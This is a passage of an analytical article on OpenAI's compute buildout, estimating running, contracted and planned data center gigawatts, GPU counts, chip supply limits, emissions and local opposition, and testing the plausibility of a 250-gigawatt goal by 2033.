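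But flexibility is much cheaper than building a gas plant beside a data center. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, so leaving it idle 2 percent of the time wastes about $170 million a year. In November 2026, OpenAI promised to cut power use during grid emergencies at the US campuses it develops directly, starting with up to a gigawatt at a planned site in Effingham County, Georgia, according to Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*. John McCarrick, its head of energy policy, recalled that another large company had insisted a year earlier that data centers must be available 99.999 percent of the time, but said, "I don't think anybody's doing that now."

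### Eighty-three million GPUs

At the ratio of power to chips planned for Abilene, 250 gigawatts would run about 83 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Crusoe has disclosed that each of the site's eight buildings will hold 50,000 of these GPUs, according to Epoch AI. That makes 400,000 GPUs for 1.2 gigawatts of total facility power, or 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips draw more power each, so 250 gigawatts would run fewer of them, about 64 million by Bernstein's rack count.

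Building a fleet of 83 million GPUs evenly over eight years would take about 10 million a year, and even adding a gigawatt a week would take only 17 million. The widely repeated claim that OpenAI would need 30 million GPUs a year is therefore too high for construction alone. It could be right for replacements if wear or obsolescence forced OpenAI to replace a Blackwell fleet every 2.8 years or a Rubin fleet every 2.1 years. If the chips lasted five years, OpenAI would need 17 million Blackwells or 13 million Rubins a year once the fleet was complete.

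Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million of Nvidia's older H100s. Each Abilene GPU has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so 83 million of them would have about ten times as much as all those chips combined. In an average year, OpenAI would have to install more computing power than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had. Epoch projects that the Shackelford County site, due in 2028, will have about two and a half times as much computing power per gigawatt as Abilene, but such gains do little to reduce the number of chips that factories must make to use 250 gigawatts.

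Nearly all of this would have to come from a few suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) makes Nvidia's GPUs using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Gardizy named both as bottlenecks. Each Blackwell GPU combines two large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 83 million GPUs would need about 660 million stacks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in large volumes. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Industry estimates put its packaging capacity at roughly a million wafers a year going into 2026, and one wafer holds about 15 Blackwell-sized packages. On those rough numbers, OpenAI would need all of that capacity for more than five years. TSMC is adding capacity, but Nvidia's other customers and its competitors want it too.

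### Emissions

Another common claim is that 250 gigawatts would emit twice as much carbon dioxide as ExxonMobil. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so generating 2,190 terawatt-hours from gas would emit nearly 900 million tonnes a year. The jet-engine turbines at Abilene are less efficient, so a fleet of them would emit closer to 1.1 billion tonnes. ExxonMobil's own operations emit roughly 100 million tonnes a year, or perhaps 600 to 800 million including the fuel its customers burn.

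The claim is therefore far too low if it refers to the company's operations and probably too high if it includes the company's products. To reach twice the larger total at full load, OpenAI would need a dirtier mix than gas alone, with a substantial share of coal. DeSmog reports that coal and gas supply just under 60 percent of data centers' electricity worldwide. If the two fuels contribute about equally, that mix emits roughly as much per megawatt-hour as efficient gas plants. OpenAI's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is supposed to get 70 percent of its power from solar, wind and batteries, while the one in Shackelford County will run on gas.

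### Local opposition and OpenAI's pledge

Many residents near proposed data centers worry about their electricity bills. US utilities planned to invest $532 billion from 2025 through 2027, 91 percent more than in the previous three years, according to Wynne. Regulators are trying to make data centers pay their share, but an analysis by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, cited by Denning, found that households could still subsidize them. OpenAI argues that its steady demand can help other customers by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. This is plausible where the grid has spare capacity, but less so where utilities must build new plants and lines.

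Opposition to data centers has already led to new restrictions. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has a small Stargate site, has banned future data centers. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on building data centers, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

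Two days later, OpenAI pledged to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It also promised financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers would not have to pay for power lines or plants if it delayed or canceled a project. This addresses the risk of overbuilding that Denning described. OpenAI also asked state regulators to require other large customers to provide similar protection.

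The words "owns and operates" exclude Abilene and the campus OpenAI is leasing in southern Ohio. Some rented sites have separate arrangements. In Wisconsin, OpenAI's developer partners are covering the full cost of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, which set out the company's earlier pledges in January 2026.

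## How much capacity OpenAI has running, under contract and planned

As of December 2026, OpenAI probably has at least 2.5 gigawatts of compute running. It has signed contracts for roughly 22 gigawatts and plans to have 30 by 2030. Headlines often present the contracted or planned capacity as if it were already running.

### Capacity in operation

Early press accounts put OpenAI's starting capacity at 230 megawatts but gave different dates for it. Goldman dated the figure to the start of 2025, while The Information dated it to the start of 2024. OpenAI's capacity grew about eightfold in one year by Goldman's date, or in two years by The Information's.

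OpenAI's own numbers support The Information's reporting. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She did not say when in each year the figures applied, but she set the 2025 figure beside annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. OpenAI took in only $13 billion in all of 2025, according to Shi (2026), in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测*, so the 2025 figure is almost certainly for the end of the year. On that reading, the 230 megawatts fits the end of 2023, and OpenAI entered 2025 with about 600 megawatts.

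The 1.9 gigawatts was also a little less than OpenAI had expected. In his note, Altman forecast "north of 2GW" by the end of 2025, and The Information reported a forecast of 2.4 gigawatts. The gap between 1.9 and 2.4 may come mostly from counting power differently. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so 1.9 gigawatts of IT power would need about 2.5 gigawatts of facility power. OpenAI has not said which kind of power it counts.

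No company-wide figure for 2026 has turned up, but the Abilene site is well documented. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, bringing the site to 824 megawatts of IT power, up from about 206 at the end of 2025. Adding the 618 megawatts added since then to OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts gives about 2.5 gigawatts, assuming that OpenAI has not given up capacity elsewhere.

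The true total is probably higher, because Abilene supplied only about a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and the rest came from other companies' data centers. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, named Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras among the suppliers, but none of them has disclosed how much it added for OpenAI in 2026. In September, a person familiar with OpenAI's figures told the *New York Times* that the company was still very short of compute (Bao and Zhang).

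| Date | Operational capacity | Where |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.2 GW | All of OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | 0.6 GW | All of OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | All of OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 0.62 GW of IT power | Abilene, six buildings |
| November 2026 | 0.82 GW of IT power (estimate) | Abilene, eight buildings |
| November 2026 | At least 2.5 GW (calculated) | All of OpenAI |

### The Stargate sites from above

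Epoch AI surveyed the seven US Stargate sites in April 2026. Its analysts look for chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and estimate a data center's power capacity from the size of this equipment. They check the result against permits and company statements.

Plans for the seven sites totaled more than 9 gigawatts of facility power, close to New York City's peak demand. Only Abilene was running, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts. Five of the others are large campuses of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts each, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Epoch AI expected all five to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, though builders were still laying foundations at some of them. The seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and will probably have a data center of no more than 0.3 gigawatts.

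Epoch's April estimate for Abilene was too high, and Epoch has since halved it. Four buildings looked finished in satellite images, which can show roofs and chillers but not whether the chips inside are working. Five days after the survey, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, enough for only two of the buildings.

The whole Abilene campus now appears to be running, at about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, an eighth of the capacity planned for the seven sites. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt in July 2026, and the campus seems to have done so about four months late. The Shackelford County campus still had nothing running in July, according to Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

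SoftBank's two sites are further behind. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Five new Stargate sites* that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and that it and the site in Milam County, Texas, could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Epoch could see no large data center under construction at Lordstown in April 2026, and it expects the Milam County site to be finished in late 2028. SB Energy, which is building the Milam County site, disclosed in a securities filing that it has no operational data centers and about 800 megawatts under construction, TechRepublic reported.

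### Capacity under contract

OpenAI passed its US target of 10 gigawatts under contract by April 2026, after adding more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Amazon accounted for 2 of those gigawatts, according to The Decoder. OpenAI called this ahead of schedule, which is true of the original 2029 deadline. But it came up to four months after the end-of-2025 date that OpenAI and its partners promised in September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

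OpenAI did not list the contracts behind the April figure. The largest known contracts are with Oracle, for 6 gigawatts, and Shi reported in July that most of that capacity was still in development. Amazon will supply 2 gigawatts using its own Trainium chips, as part of an eight-year cloud agreement worth $138 billion. OpenAI has promised to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft but has given no timetable.

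The biggest deal since April is the lease in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium plant. OpenAI (2026) says the lease covers about 8 gigawatts of IT power, not the 10 gigawatts in many headlines. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely using existing power infrastructure, and to keep building through 2032. Everything after the first phase needs new power plants and transmission lines.

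SB Energy will own and run the Ohio campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity becomes available, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. A large share of OpenAI's contracted capacity could therefore go unbuilt without OpenAI breaking any commitment. Nvidia, which is guaranteeing part of the project, has so far committed to supporting only the first 4.25 gigawatts.

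OpenAI is taking on more of the work itself in Effingham County, Georgia, where it has assembled the land for a campus called Project Camellia and signed with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity between 2028 and 2032. Li reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* that the first few hundred megawatts should arrive in 2028 and that the full campus would cost more than $30 billion. That is less than $10 billion per gigawatt, so the price almost certainly leaves out the chips. When OpenAI announced the project in July, it was still looking for partners to help finance and develop the campus.

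A smaller deal should produce capacity sooner. TensorWave, a cloud company backed by the chipmaker AMD, agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts from several US sites, with delivery starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026).

| Announced | Contract | Capacity | Delivery |
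|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | All US contracts to that date, including Amazon | More than 10 GW | Some running, most large sites due by late 2028 |
| July 2026 | Georgia Power, Effingham County | 3.2 GW of electricity | 2028 to 2032 |
| August 2026 | SB Energy, Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW of IT power | 2028 to 2032 |
| November 2026 | TensorWave, several US sites | 0.46 GW | 2027 to early 2028 |

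These add up to about 22 gigawatts. The sum is rough because it mixes facility power with IT power, and because the April total may include capacity already running. It leaves out the 26 gigawatts of chips in OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, because those chips have to go into data centers and adding both would count many gigawatts twice. The TensorWave sites, for example, will use chips from OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD.

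### Canceled projects and the move to leasing

OpenAI has also dropped or paused some planned projects. It had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took up the expansion instead and is working with Crusoe on a 900-megawatt site next door. OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Europe now barely features in its portfolio, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

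The cancellations are small compared with the Ohio lease, which is almost nine times the size of the cancelled Abilene expansion. But they show that OpenAI's plans for a site can change after construction has begun nearby, and that a list of announced projects will overstate what eventually opens.

The original Stargate joint venture struggled, Shi reports, and OpenAI now uses the name for all of its data center plans. Most of its compute spending goes to outside cloud companies. In January 2026 Friar described the approach as "partnering rather than owning," with money committed in stages as demand appears. Renting also makes OpenAI's schedule depend on its partners. That may be why it hired Brent Mayo, who had built data centers for Elon Musk's xAI, to make sure that partners finish on time.

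The team Altman set up to deliver this capacity has changed leaders twice in the past year. Hoeschele, its first leader, left for Meta with two colleagues. Katti, who succeeded him, gave up the role in October 2026 and became an adviser. Uday Ruddarraju, a former xAI executive, now runs both compute and infrastructure.

### The plan for 30 gigawatts

In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors it was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that it had another 14 in sight. The memo was written to persuade investors that OpenAI was pulling ahead of Anthropic, to which OpenAI attributed 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027.

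The investor memo's 30-gigawatt target was not new, but its date seems to have moved about three years earlier. When Altman outlined plans for 30 gigawatts in October 2025, he spread the $1.4 trillion cost over the years to 2033, according to Shi. So a month after the Slack note, the plans OpenAI had described publicly came to about an eighth of the 250 gigawatts for the same year.

| Stated | Plan or goal | Status in December 2026 |
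|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Secure 10 GW in the US by 2029 | Met in April 2026, in contracts |
| September 2025 | 250 GW by 2033 | Internal aspiration |
| October 2025 | 30 GW, with spending spread to 2033 | Replaced by an earlier date |
| April 2026 | "Low-double-digit" gigawatts within a year | Unlikely for running capacity |
| April 2026 | 30 GW by 2030 | Contracts cover part of it |

The one-year forecast, which Quartz took from press accounts of the memo, looks out of reach if it refers to running capacity. OpenAI would need at least 10 gigawatts running by about April 2027, and most of its big campuses will not be finished until late 2028. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 after the midterm elections. Friar told CNBC that week that the US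 expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Both reports can be true if OpenAI keeps building but expects some sites to open later.

The 2030 target is more plausible, but OpenAI has not yet signed enough to meet it. If everything under contract in April is running by the end of 2030, and SB Energy and Georgia Power deliver at an even pace, Ohio would have about 4.4 gigawatts and Georgia 1.9. With TensorWave, OpenAI would have 17 to 19 gigawatts in all, depending on whether the April total included existing capacity. It would still need 11 to 13 more from deals it has yet to announce, at sites that can open within four years.

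### The growth needed to reach 250 gigawatts

To go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 250 at the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to multiply its capacity by about 132 in eight years, which means growing by 84 percent a year.

| End of year | Capacity at 84% annual growth | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 GW | 1.6 GW |
| 2027 | 6.4 GW | 2.9 GW |
| 2028 | 12 GW | 5.4 GW |
| 2029 | 22 GW | 10 GW |
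| 2030 | 40 GW | 18 GW |
| 2031 | 74 GW | 34 GW |
| 2032 | 136 GW | 62 GW |
| 2033 | 250 GW | 114 GW |

OpenAI could stay near this path for the next two years. If all seven Stargate sites open by the end of 2028, along with TensorWave's sites and the first phases in Ohio and Georgia, OpenAI would have about 13 gigawatts, not counting Amazon's 2. But this requires the sites to open on time. If the six unfinished Stargate sites slipped into 2029, the total would be below 5 gigawatts.

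OpenAI's plan for 30 gigawatts by 2030 falls short of the 40 it would need that year to be on the path to 250 by 2033. If it has 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030, it would have to add about 73 a year for three years, or 1.4 a week, to reach the goal. Adding Altman's gigawatt a week from the start of 2031 would bring it to only 186 by the end of 2033. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, four years at the same rate would bring it to 238.

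OpenAI's capacity has so far grown much faster than 84 percent a year, roughly tripling in 2024 and again in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 250 gigawatts in mid-2030, more than three years early.

That record is weak evidence, because the amounts were small. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, about as much as one large campus, and could get most of it by renting a bigger share of what cloud companies were already building. A customer can't keep growing that way once it needs more than the whole industry has. The path requires 114 gigawatts in 2033 alone, which is 88 times the 2025 addition and about twice the capacity that Goldman Sachs counted in all the world's data centers. Suppliers of chips, turbines and transformers would all have to grow at roughly OpenAI's pace, and they have recently expanded far more slowly.

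To have 250 gigawatts running by the end of 2033, builders would have to start work on the last campuses between mid-2030 and the end of 2032, because the sites Epoch tracks have taken 1 to 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to their first gigawatt. Very large campuses take longer: OpenAI signed the Ohio leases in August 2026 for buildings that SB Energy will not finish until 2032. With a similar lead time, OpenAI would have to sign for all 250 gigawatts by about the end of 2027, more than eleven times what it has under contract now.
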